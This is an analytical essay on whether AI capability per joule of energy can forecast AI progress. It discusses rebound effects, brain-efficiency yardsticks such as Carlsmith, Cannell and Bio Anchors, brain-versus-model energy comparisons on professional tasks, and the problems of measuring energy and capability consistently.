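The M4 Max is 3.7 times better per watt, but the H100s are 3.0 times better per joule because they finish so much sooner. Watts may be the right measure for a laptop that must not overheat. Joules are the right unit for deciding how much work a gigawatt can do, so the 5.3× headline figure is the wrong one for that purpose.

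### Catching up with a fixed target

None of this undermines the study's main finding that small models have got much better at questions that once needed large ones. But it is unclear how much this helps a forecaster predict what the largest models will do next.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues graded each query's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it in August 2025. Local models' overall success on chat messages rose from 29% in 2023 to 98% in 2025, and their success on reasoning questions of medium difficulty rose by 54 percentage points. But their success on the hardest group, 134 problems that the researchers had labelled unsolvable for current models, rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. Accuracy per watt can therefore rise fast while success on the hardest problems barely changes.

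The measure also has a ceiling, because accuracy on the same queries can rise from 71.3% by a factor of at most 1.4. Anyone using the ratio to follow the frontier would have to keep adding harder questions, and the results from each new set would not be comparable with earlier ones. A scale without a ceiling, such as the ECI, would avoid this problem.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose the ratio for tracking how much AI work can move from data centres to local machines, not for predicting capability jumps. In a shorter web article, also called *Intelligence Per Watt*, they write that frontier labs are "right to build large models" and that people should stop using them for jobs like drafting an email. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) does suggest that a formal definition of energy efficiency may help forecast what lies beyond current scaling trends, but it doesn't test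 this. It also warns that comparisons mean little unless researchers state exactly what they counted.

Catch-up progress could still help the frontier if companies used the electricity it saved for longer reasoning or more experiments. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries, with software that sent easy ones to small models on local machines and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than if every query had gone to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, since the local hardware was less efficient than the data centre's. The ratio would predict frontier progress only if companies fairly reliably put such savings into longer reasoning or experiments.

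### The rebound effect

Critics can object that efficiency gains do not free up electricity for a developer to redirect, because people ask for more tasks and longer ones when each task gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, the extra use exceeds the saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

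The arithmetic is simple:

**total energy = number of tasks × energy per task**

If energy per task falls to a tenth, total energy use rises by half when people ask for 15 times as many tasks, but falls by half when they ask for only five times as many.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that AI is in the first situation. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a near-frontier model in January 2025 at roughly a tenth of the usual inference price. Demand then soared as bulk document processing, continuous code generation and similar uses became affordable. The paper concludes that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market by more than tenfold.

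That is a lot to conclude from one episode. Demand for AI was already growing quickly, partly because the models were improving, and some of the growth after January 2025 would have happened at the old prices. Ostrovsky gives a more cautious account, in which larger models and the customers they attract outweigh the savings from efficiency. On either account, the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled each year while the energy needed for a given capability has fallen. Saad-Falcon and colleagues raise the same concern about local AI, where agents that run constantly could use up the savings, but they have not measured this effect.

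Because of the rebound effect, a forecaster cannot infer efficiency from total electricity use, or total use from efficiency. But the effect doesn't show that capability per joule is a bad predictor of capability. Advocates can reasonably reply that the extra use is how efficiency turns into capability. Take the 20-billion-parameter model on the original chip again, and suppose a developer will use 290,000 joules on one hard problem. At 290 joules per thousand tokens, that is enough for a million tokens of reasoning. If chips become twice as efficient and a model half the size works just as well, each token takes a quarter as much energy, and the same 290,000 joules are enough for about four million. If the longer reasoning solves a problem that the shorter could not, the efficiency gain has produced a new ability with the same amount of electricity.

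This is part of what has happened. Reasoning models use far more tokens per task than their predecessors, and Ostrovsky notes that agents take in longer inputs, use more computing power to process them and write longer outputs than chatbots do. Developers could afford much less of this if each token still cost what it did a few years ago.

But a lot of the extra use goes to serving more people, which does not make a model more capable, although the revenue may pay for a later one that is. ChatGPT, for example, grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. And more reasoning helps only when the model can make good use of it.

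The reply therefore works only if the forecaster also knows how the saved energy is used. A fourfold fall in energy per token could produce four times as many recipe suggestions or four times as many attempts at an unsolved research problem. Capability per joule would be the same in both cases, but only the second would be likely to advance the frontier soon. An advocate of the ratio would also need figures on tokens per task and on the share of computing power that companies devote to research, and companies mostly don't publish these figures.

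## The brain as a yardstick, and the objection to it

A forecaster who knows how fast capability per joule is rising still can't say how far it has to rise before something important happens. The human brain seems to offer a reference point. It runs on about 20 watts and is the only known system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If machines are approaching the brain's efficiency at a steady rate, the forecaster can easily calculate when they will reach it.

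Forecasters used the brain as a yardstick for computation before they used it for energy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers got there in 2008, so the hardware forecast was nearly perfect, as Yudkowsky points out, but human-level AI did not follow.

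### From watts to computation

To compare a brain with a chip, a forecaster needs to know how much computation the brain does on its 20 watts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

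Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

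The range matters a great deal for anyone who wants a date. The H100's peak of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2022 and the 40% yearly improvement in AI chips together give the following:

| Brain's computation | Power for H100s to match it | Compared with 20 W | Year chips match the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second | 7 W | 0.35× | Before 2022 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 700 W | 35× | About 2033 |
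| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 70,000 W | 3,500× | About 2046 |

So uncertainty about one number in neuroscience moves the date by more than two decades. (The table also flatters the chips, because it assumes that they always run at peak speed and never wait for memory.)

### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

Jacob Cannell, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, took a different approach and asked how much room physics leaves for anything more efficient than the brain. The argument of Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can cost:

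**minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that no useful computer could run at this limit, because a switch that uses so little energy gives the wrong result about half the time. Cutting errors to 1% takes about 0.1 electronvolts, and a very reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the limit.

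Moving a bit also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of elements, each about a nanometre long, and assigns each element the same 0.1 to 1 electronvolts. This predicts that sending one bit one millimetre takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which agrees well with measurements of chips. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring and sends about 10 bits per second along it, so its signals need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

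The synapses need energy too. Each performs something like a multiplication, using a flow of charged particles where a digital chip would use switches. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles per multiplication, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain and brings the minimum to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell budgets 10 watts for the brain, not 20, and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit.

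If the brain is already close to the physical limit of efficiency, machines that match it will have used up most of the possible improvement. Cannell therefore expects human-level AI to arrive near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, and to advance more gradually after that. He also expects AI hardware to become more like the brain, since physics would allow few other ways to be so efficient. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving about a million-fold after matching it, and AI might far surpass people very quickly.

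But Cannell thinks human-level AI could arrive before 20-watt machines do. A GPU from 2021 already performed about as many operations per second as the brain, using about 30 times the power. But it had too little memory. A brain-sized network would fill about 1,000 such GPUs, and reading all its connection strengths from memory 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. Batching solves much of this problem by letting the same 1,000 GPUs run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, at about 1 kilowatt per copy. Cannell thinks the main thing missing was knowledge of how to build and train the network.

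*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the physics in Cannell's analysis. A computer erasing a bit, however reliable the bit is, only has to turn the Landauer minimum into heat, because it can in principle recover the rest of the energy. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The theoretical minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000.

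Cannell replied that recovering the energy would take reversible computers, which hardly anybody is working on and which may never be practical. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This concession weakens his claim about thermodynamics much more than it weakens a forecast about the chips that companies will buy in the next decade. The distinction between conventional and reversible computing may also explain why Yudkowsky puts the brain at half a million times the thermodynamic minimum. Physicists tend to side with the critics on the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert expects that signals travelling along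 nerves don't come near it either.

This dispute matters little for predicting when AI will first match people, because physical limits mainly affect how far hardware can improve after that. Even *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, which disputes the estimate for wires, grants that the disagreement has no direct bearing on the risk from AI.

### Why not just buy the energy?

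In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that energy efficiency is irrelevant to predicting AI. If a system were smarter than any human and thought a thousand times faster, its builders would not care that it used 10,000 times as much energy per computation, just as the engineers who built the first aeroplanes weren't trying to match the energy efficiency of birds. Kokotajlo put energy at less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so chip designers can use more of it to make chips faster or cheaper to manufacture.

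Cannell answered that an AI needing a billion times the brain's energy would be too expensive to train, so efficiency must matter at some point. Kokotajlo replied that a design consuming a billion kilograms of cheese per second would also fail, yet nobody forecasts AI from its cheese consumption. A constraint matters to the forecast only if it binds at the quantities that builders will actually need.

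Cannell's own figures suggest that it doesn't. He put power and cooling for a 1-kilowatt agent at about $2,000 a year. Renting the hardware would cost about $5,000 a year at the cheapest rates, electricity included, and at least $20,000 for the GPUs that large companies use. Cannell thought this left AI with little or no cost advantage over low-paid manual labour and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. Kokotajlo conceded that an agent duller than a dull person would not transform the economy any time soon at $20,000 a year. But he expected that a few more years of research, or perhaps only months or days, would produce agents smarter than a smart person at the same price, and that progress would be explosive from that point.

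Kokotajlo is right that efficiency cannot be used to predict when the first agent will arrive. He and Cannell agreed that an efficiency gap of 100 or 1,000 times would not stop anybody, and Cannell put the gap for GPUs at about 100. Cannell's figure is more useful for estimating how many agents the world could run. The 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 could power about 30 million agents at 1 kilowatt each, or 1.5 billion at 20 watts.

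### Yudkowsky's 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky has a more general objection, which would hold even if energy were scarce and expensive. In his essay, an imaginary opponent forecasts AI by adding up the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain. Yudkowsky answers that the brain also consumes about 20 watts, and asks whether human-level AI should therefore arrive once technology can supply a computer with 20 watts. The opponent agrees that this is absurd. Yudkowsky argues that forecasts based on the brain's computation rest on the same reasoning, and that they sound more plausible only because people know in some detail how differently brains and computers use energy, but know much less about how each uses computation.

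In Yudkowsky's account, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power but know almost nothing about the other two. As knowledge grows, the computing power needed falls while the amount available rises, and the two could meet well above or below the brain's level.

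The essay has Moravec reply, reasonably, that evolution produced general intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers with as much computing power as the brain should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same logic, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

A defender of the yardstick can answer the 20-watt example by narrowing the claim to computers that do a person's work on 20 watts. That is much harder than giving a computer 20 watts, and it depends on knowledge as well as hardware. But the narrower claim is much less useful for forecasting, because developers will run the first AI that can do the work at whatever power it needs, and the 20-watt version may come years later.

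### What became of Bio Anchors

The most ambitious forecast of this kind, the 2020 report Bio Anchors by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, is now old enough to check. Bio Anchors estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Cotra estimated the compute required by taking a weighted average of several guesses from biology. Some started from the computation of one human brain, and the most extreme counted every brain in evolutionary history. The central estimate for AGI was the 2050s.

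The blogger Scott Alexander has since gone back over the forecast. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Cotra was also right that progress would come from scale and would be fairly smooth. The report ignored the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller mistake. The large one was algorithmic progress. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and projections to check a later version of the model. The forecast for computation below is the total divided by the forecast for algorithms:

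| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. The effect on dates is large because errors in growth rates compound. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve factors of ten, which would take about 22 years to cover at 3.6× a year and about 12 years at 10.7×. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the later version of the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

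Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate came mainly from one paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later work found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching the old image system was one of the easy ones.

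The brain contributed surprisingly little to the successes or the failure. Alexander reports that keeping only the human brain anchor, with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. The inputs that held up were trends in spending and chip prices, which a forecaster could extend without knowing any biology.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's review, found a further problem with Cotra's assumption that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra had based this figure partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, Schneider-Joseph's point was that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they gave almost no information about the algorithms of 2020.

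Yudkowsky was partly right, since the input that proved wrong was the estimate of how fast knowledge about building AI would grow. But he also expected a paradigm change to make such calculations obsolete, and Alexander finds that none had come by early 2026. With a better estimate of algorithmic progress, Cotra's method would have given a date close to the one many forecasters now expect.

### A brain and a model on the same task

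Since 2026 it has been possible to compare the energy that human brains and AI models use on the same professional tasks. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 220 tasks from *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark based on real work by professionals in 44 occupations. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used an average of 119 watt-hours (0.430 megajoules) per task, counting electricity for processors and memory but not for cooling. The median task takes an expert 2.34 hours. At 20 watts, the expert's brain uses 47 watt-hours in that time, so the model used about 2.6 times as much.

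The model finishes in about 23 minutes on average and draws roughly 316 watts, which is about 16 times the brain's power for a sixth of the time. (Cannell's guess of 1 kilowatt per agent was not far off.) The result is sensitive to how long the expert takes. *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains*, a blog post with a rougher version of this comparison, uses 404 minutes. At that length, the brain would use 135 watt-hours and GLM 5.2 would be slightly more efficient.

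These figures count the energy used in one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert's work on about 58% of tasks, weighted by the economic importance of each occupation. Another AI model judged the work, and agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 checks. Dividing 119 by 0.58 gives 206 watt-hours per success, more than four times the brain's figure. Repeated attempts help little, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. When Zeinali and colleagues ran every task four times, energy use roughly quadrupled and the value of the successful work rose by only 26%. The comparison favors the experts, because the benchmark treats their finished work as the standard and ignores anybody who would have done the task badly.

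But a brain needs a body, and a resting adult's body uses about 100 watts in total. Over the same 2.34 hours, that comes to 234 watt-hours, slightly more than GLM 5.2 uses per success. The expert's laptop also draws more power than the expert's brain, at about 30 watts.

The energy used to train a model and to raise a human expert is harder to compare. Raising an expert for 25 years at 100 watts takes about 22 megawatt-hours. If the expert then works for 72,000 hours, or about 31,000 tasks, the upbringing adds roughly 710 watt-hours to each task. Zeinali and colleagues give no training energy for GLM 5.2, but if its developer used 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation, training took about 5,000 megawatt-hours, enough to raise more than 200 people. Spread over 100 million successful tasks, that adds only 50 watt-hours to each.

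| What the comparison includes | Expert | GLM 5.2 | Model ÷ expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only, one attempt | 47 Wh | 119 Wh | 2.6 |
| Failed attempts as well | 47 Wh | 206 Wh | 4.4 |
| The rest of the body as well | 234 Wh | 206 Wh | 0.9 |
| Upbringing and training as well | about 950 Wh | about 260 Wh | 0.3 |

The last row depends heavily on how many people use the model. If it completes only a million tasks before a better one replaces it, training adds about 5,000 watt-hours to each, and the model uses more than five times as much energy as the expert.

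Whether AI has already matched the brain's efficiency therefore depends on which row a forecaster chooses. The simplest version of the milestone, using less energy per attempt than the brain, passed without much notice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, released in August 2025, used about 29 watt-hours per attempt in the same tests, compared with the brain's 47. But it produced less than half as much value per task as GLM 5.2, so a small model can beat the brain on energy per attempt and still be far from the frontier.

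### What the brain does differently

The brain still uses far less energy than AI to learn. A 20-watt brain uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours in 25 years, less than a thousandth of the energy of the training run imagined above. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, a review in *Current Biology*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also put the brain's energy use for a lifetime of learning orders of magnitude below that of AI. They look for the causes in the brain's architecture, signals and learning methods.

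Sparse activity partly explains the brain's efficiency. At the firing rates Carlsmith gives, a typical neuron is silent for seconds at a time and uses little energy on signalling until it fires. Language models with few active parameters save energy in a loosely similar way. The brain also keeps memory and processing in one place, because a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to the incoming signal. A GPU, by contrast, must constantly fetch connection strengths from memory. Cannell estimates that leaving them in place and sending only the neurons' outputs over long distances cuts data traffic about 10,000-fold.

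Toyoizumi and colleagues point out that the brain's energy use hardly changes between hard thinking and rest, a feature engineers often overlook. They suggest that the brain may use quiet periods for background work that reduces the energy needed for active thinking later. They recommend borrowing such principles only where they help engineers. AI developers have so far made progress with very little imitation of the brain. Cannell expected a brain-sized network to need about 1,000 GPUs, whereas GLM 5.2 matched experts on more than half of its tasks using eight GPUs, all with conventional separate memory.

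## Whether capability per joule can be measured consistently

GLM 5.2 used either 2.6 or 0.3 times as much energy as a human expert, depending on what the comparison counted. Comparisons between AI models are also inconsistent, because researchers count different things as the energy of a task. Capability itself is hard to measure consistently because it has no unit.

### Points are not a unit of ability

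Benchmark points, unlike joules, aren't all the same size and have no true zero. If one model improves from 40% to 50% on a maths test and another from 85% to 95%, both gain ten points, but the last questions on a test may be far harder than the ones in the middle. A score of zero also doesn't mean a complete lack of mathematical ability, so a model that scores 60% isn't twice as capable as one that scores 30%. Both problems remain when the scores are divided by joules.

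The ECI has the same problem, because its zero is arbitrary. Suppose model A scores 150 and uses 300 joules per task, while model B scores 130 and uses 250. A gets 0.50 points per joule and B gets 0.52, so B looks more efficient. If Epoch AI had set the whole scale 100 points lower, A would get 0.17 points per joule and B 0.12, so A would look more efficient.

The distances between ECI scores also depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. The problem is worse because benchmark writers design tests to separate the models available at the time. If newer tests covered narrower ranges of ability, a slowdown could look like steady progress.

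METR's time horizon does have a zero and a unit, but hours per joule can rise while ECI points per joule fall. Five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If a new model scores 160 where its predecessor scored 150, and uses twice the energy, its points per joule fall by almost half while its hours per joule roughly double. No measurement can determine which of these is the true change in capability per joule.

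### Fixing the score

A forecaster can avoid most of this by choosing a score and asking how much energy it takes to reach it:

**energy at score S = lowest energy per task among models that score at least S**

Measuring the energy needed to reach a fixed score requires only that the benchmark rank models in order of capability. The quantity being compared is in joules, so "the energy needed for this score has halved" has a clear meaning.

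The word "lowest" matters because models with similar scores can use very different amounts of energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 setups of open models on seven benchmarks, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two setups. Among those that scored at least 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. In the main comparison, 61 of 82 setups used more energy than another setup that scored at least as well, typically about three to five times more. One IBM model used 27 times as much energy as a Google model that slightly outscored it.

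Trends depend on this choice too. Across all the setups, energy per benchmark point showed no detectable trend with release date, but the lowest figure to date improved between 5-fold and 32-fold, depending on the hardware. A forecaster who averages over models could therefore miss a large drop in the minimum energy needed to reach a score. The sample has few models from before mid-2025, so neither trend result is very firm.

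Even when comparing energy use at a fixed score, misjudging a score near the top by a few points could change the energy figure several-fold. On each class of hardware that Yang and Armour compared, some setup without reasoning came within five points of the top score while using a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

A model's score depends on how many tokens it may generate. Yang and Armour normally capped answers at 32,000 tokens or fewer. When they raised the limit for four reasoning models, scores on the 2026 AIME rose by 7 to 25 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four to first. The longer runs used up to 6.1 times as much energy. Comparing models' energy use at a fixed score therefore also requires a fixed token limit.

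### What counts as the energy of a task

The best-documented figure for a commercial chatbot comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median text prompt to the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the processors and memory of their host machines used 0.06. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in traffic, added 0.02, and cooling and power conversion added another 0.02. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 watt-hours.

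Elsworth and colleagues also collected other published figures, which vary more than tenfold:

| Prompt | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, an open model, 2022 | 4 Wh | Measured, without batching or cooling |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | about 3 Wh | Estimated from hardware specifications |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | about 0.3 Wh | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Average ChatGPT prompt, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Stated by OpenAI's Sam Altman, with no method |
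| Median Gemini prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Measured, including the building |

Some of the fall is real progress, but two measurements of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, also differed about sixfold.

Google's figure measures electricity use better than capability. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so the figure reveals little about long or difficult requests. It can also drop sharply when Google moves ordinary questions to a smaller model. The paper reports a 33-fold fall in one year, but it doesn't hold question difficulty or answer quality fixed, so this is not a 33-fold fall in energy at a fixed score.

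The measurement boundary can change which machine appears to use less energy. Yang and Armour found that Nvidia's GB10, a desktop machine, used 0.61 times the energy of a workstation card when they counted only the GB10's GPU, but 1.03 times when they counted its whole chip package, including the memory. The workstation card's reading included its memory in both comparisons.

Batching usually makes a bigger difference. When Yang and Armour sent requests to an eight-GPU server one at a time, it used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average as under a full load, and up to 18.5 times as much. The server produced tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only a third less power. People who run models at home also mostly send requests one at a time. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, calculates from Apple's measurements that a 500-token answer from a 27-billion-parameter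 model on a new Mac Studio uses up to about 2 watt-hours, six times Altman's figure for ChatGPT.

There is no standard correction for batching, because its benefit depends on the request. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model on an H200 and asked for ten tokens of output. Batching 16 requests cut energy per token 6.3-fold when the inputs were about 500 tokens long, but only 1.2-fold at about 4,000 tokens. With the longer inputs, asking for 512 tokens of output instead of ten cut energy per token tenfold but raised total energy fivefold. A forecaster tracking joules per token would record this as a large efficiency gain, even though the job used more electricity.

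Researchers also have to decide how to count failures. Energy per correct answer is usually more useful than energy per attempt, but it can become very large when a model nearly always fails. In Yang and Armour's tests, a correct AIME answer took between 0.54 and 815 watt-hours. Leaving out setups that got less than 5% right reduced the maximum to 50 watt-hours.

Energy figures usually exclude training, as Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours does. Yang and Armour cite a 2022 estimate that inference accounted for about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy. Spreading the other two fifths across all answers would add about two thirds to the energy per answer on average, though the amount for any one model depends on how much people use it.

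Together, these choices can change the figure more than years of progress do. Counting the whole building multiplies Google's chip figure by 1.7, serving one request at a time multiplies energy by about 6.6, and including a share of training energy multiplies it by 1.7. If all three factors applied to one model, two careful teams could publish figures that differ by a factor of 19.

But a single team that keeps its methods fixed can measure energy quite consistently. Yang and Armour's repeated runs of the same benchmark typically differed by 7%. When they ran the same models on four kinds of hardware, energy use changed up to fourfold, but the models' ranking by energy use hardly changed (correlation 0.99). A series of measurements from one team using one protocol could therefore serve as an indicator, but a trend line through figures from different papers probably could not.

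### Bits per joule

Another approach is to replace benchmark points with a quantity that has a unit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes two such quantities, both measured in bits. The first is how much a system has learned of the structure of its environment. The second is how much control the system has. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control.

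The paper illustrates the first form with two open language models from the Pythia family. A model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits. The 410-million-parameter model compresses text to 3.44 bits per token and the one-billion-parameter model to 2.98, a saving of about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

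The choice of a billion tokens is arbitrary, though. Testing on ten billion would give 1 bit per joule for the same two models. A given improvement in compression also doesn't correspond to a fixed improvement in the abilities people care about, such as writing correct software. The paper calls its results "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

Its accounting rules are more useful than the ratio. Under them, researchers should measure energy at the wall socket, including cooling, where they can, and break the total down into training, inference, idle power and other uses. They should also report speed, because a machine can save energy by working extremely slowly. These rules don't require bits, and they would also make joules at a fixed score much easier to compare.

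### Dollars per joule

*Joules-to-GDP*, the October 2026 study behind the comparison with the brain, uses money as its unit. Zeinali and colleagues ran five open models on its 220 professional tasks. If a model's work matches or beats the expert's, it earns the expert's working time multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. Otherwise it earns nothing. The ratio is

**net value per joule = (value of successful work − cost of running the AI) ÷ energy of all attempts**

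GLM 5.2 earned a weighted average of $74.19 per task, cost $1.92 to run and used 0.430 megajoules, which gives $168 per megajoule. The net values below follow from the study's costs and ratios:

| Model | Net value per task | Energy per task | Net value per megajoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $72 | 0.430 MJ | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $64 | 0.516 MJ | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41 | 0.097 MJ | $418 |
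| GPT-OSS 120B | $38 | 0.137 MJ | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35 | 0.103 MJ | $336 |

The two models that did the most valuable work have the two worst ratios. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of its energy, so its ratio is better by a factor of 2.5. Somebody with a fixed supply of electricity and plenty of suitable tasks might reasonably choose Gemma, but a forecaster who used the best ratio to identify the most capable model would choose the wrong one.

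Any ratio of performance to energy can rank a weak system above a capable one if the weak system uses little enough energy. A program that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question scores about 50% and uses almost no energy, so its ratio would be higher than any language model's. Yang and Armour avoid such ratios for this reason and report score and energy separately. A new record for capability per joule may only mean that somebody has released a good small model.

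Zeinali and colleagues also show that cost and time are poor substitutes for measured energy. GPT-OSS 120B cost $1.98 per task and took 22.2 minutes, almost the same as GLM 5.2, but used 68% less energy. Renting a server costs the same per hour no matter how heavily its chips are used.

The ranking also depends partly on how many chips the researchers used to run each model. Running Qwen3.6-27B on eight H100s instead of one used 3.2 times the energy, took 22% less time and produced nearly the same value. The table shows the eight-chip result, which puts Qwen last. On one chip, its ratio would be roughly $400 per megajoule, which would move it up to second, just behind Gemma on eight chips.

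The dollar value of a model's work also depends on whom the model is compared with. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2's work with that of experts who had used AI, its net value per joule fell by 70%, although its outputs and energy use were unchanged. These experts finished about 23% sooner, and GLM 5.2 matched them only about half as often. If professionals keep adopting AI, a value-per-joule series based on their current work could decline even while models improve.

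The study's automated judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 checks (72%), but with so few checks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Two other AI judges agreed with it on 76% and 79% of comparisons. People often disagree about such work too. Zeinali and colleagues cite a study in which human judges agreed with each other 65% of the time. The human checks covered only GLM 5.2, so they can't show whether the judge favored some models over others. Judging errors could easily change the order of the three models with the lowest net value, which are only a few dollars apart. Such errors are much less likely to explain Gemma's lead over GLM 5.2, since Gemma's net value would have to be 60% lower to erase it.

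### Estimating energy for closed models

All these tests used open models, which researchers can run on their own machines. No AI company has published how its models compare in energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a method for estimating this, called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range).

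Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models from measurements of more than 20 open models, taken in over 2,400 test runs with different hardware and batching. It matches each closed model to the most similar open ones "based on observed performance", estimates its energy use from their measured power curves, and adds the energy used by host machines, idle capacity and cooling. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, so its estimates start from Google's published figure for chip energy instead.

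A company can use the results to roughly estimate how much electricity its use of AI consumes. Estimated energy for the same task varies more than 30-fold between models, and a typical session with an agent uses 27 times as much as a typical chat. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper model has the higher energy estimate.

A forecaster can't use these estimates in the same way. Suppose open models that score 70% use 100 joules per task and those that score 80% use 200. If a researcher estimates that a closed model uses 200 joules because it scores 80%, it will fit the pattern whatever it really uses. A test of the relationship between energy and scores would then only recover the rule that produced the estimates, as with the compute figures that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores.

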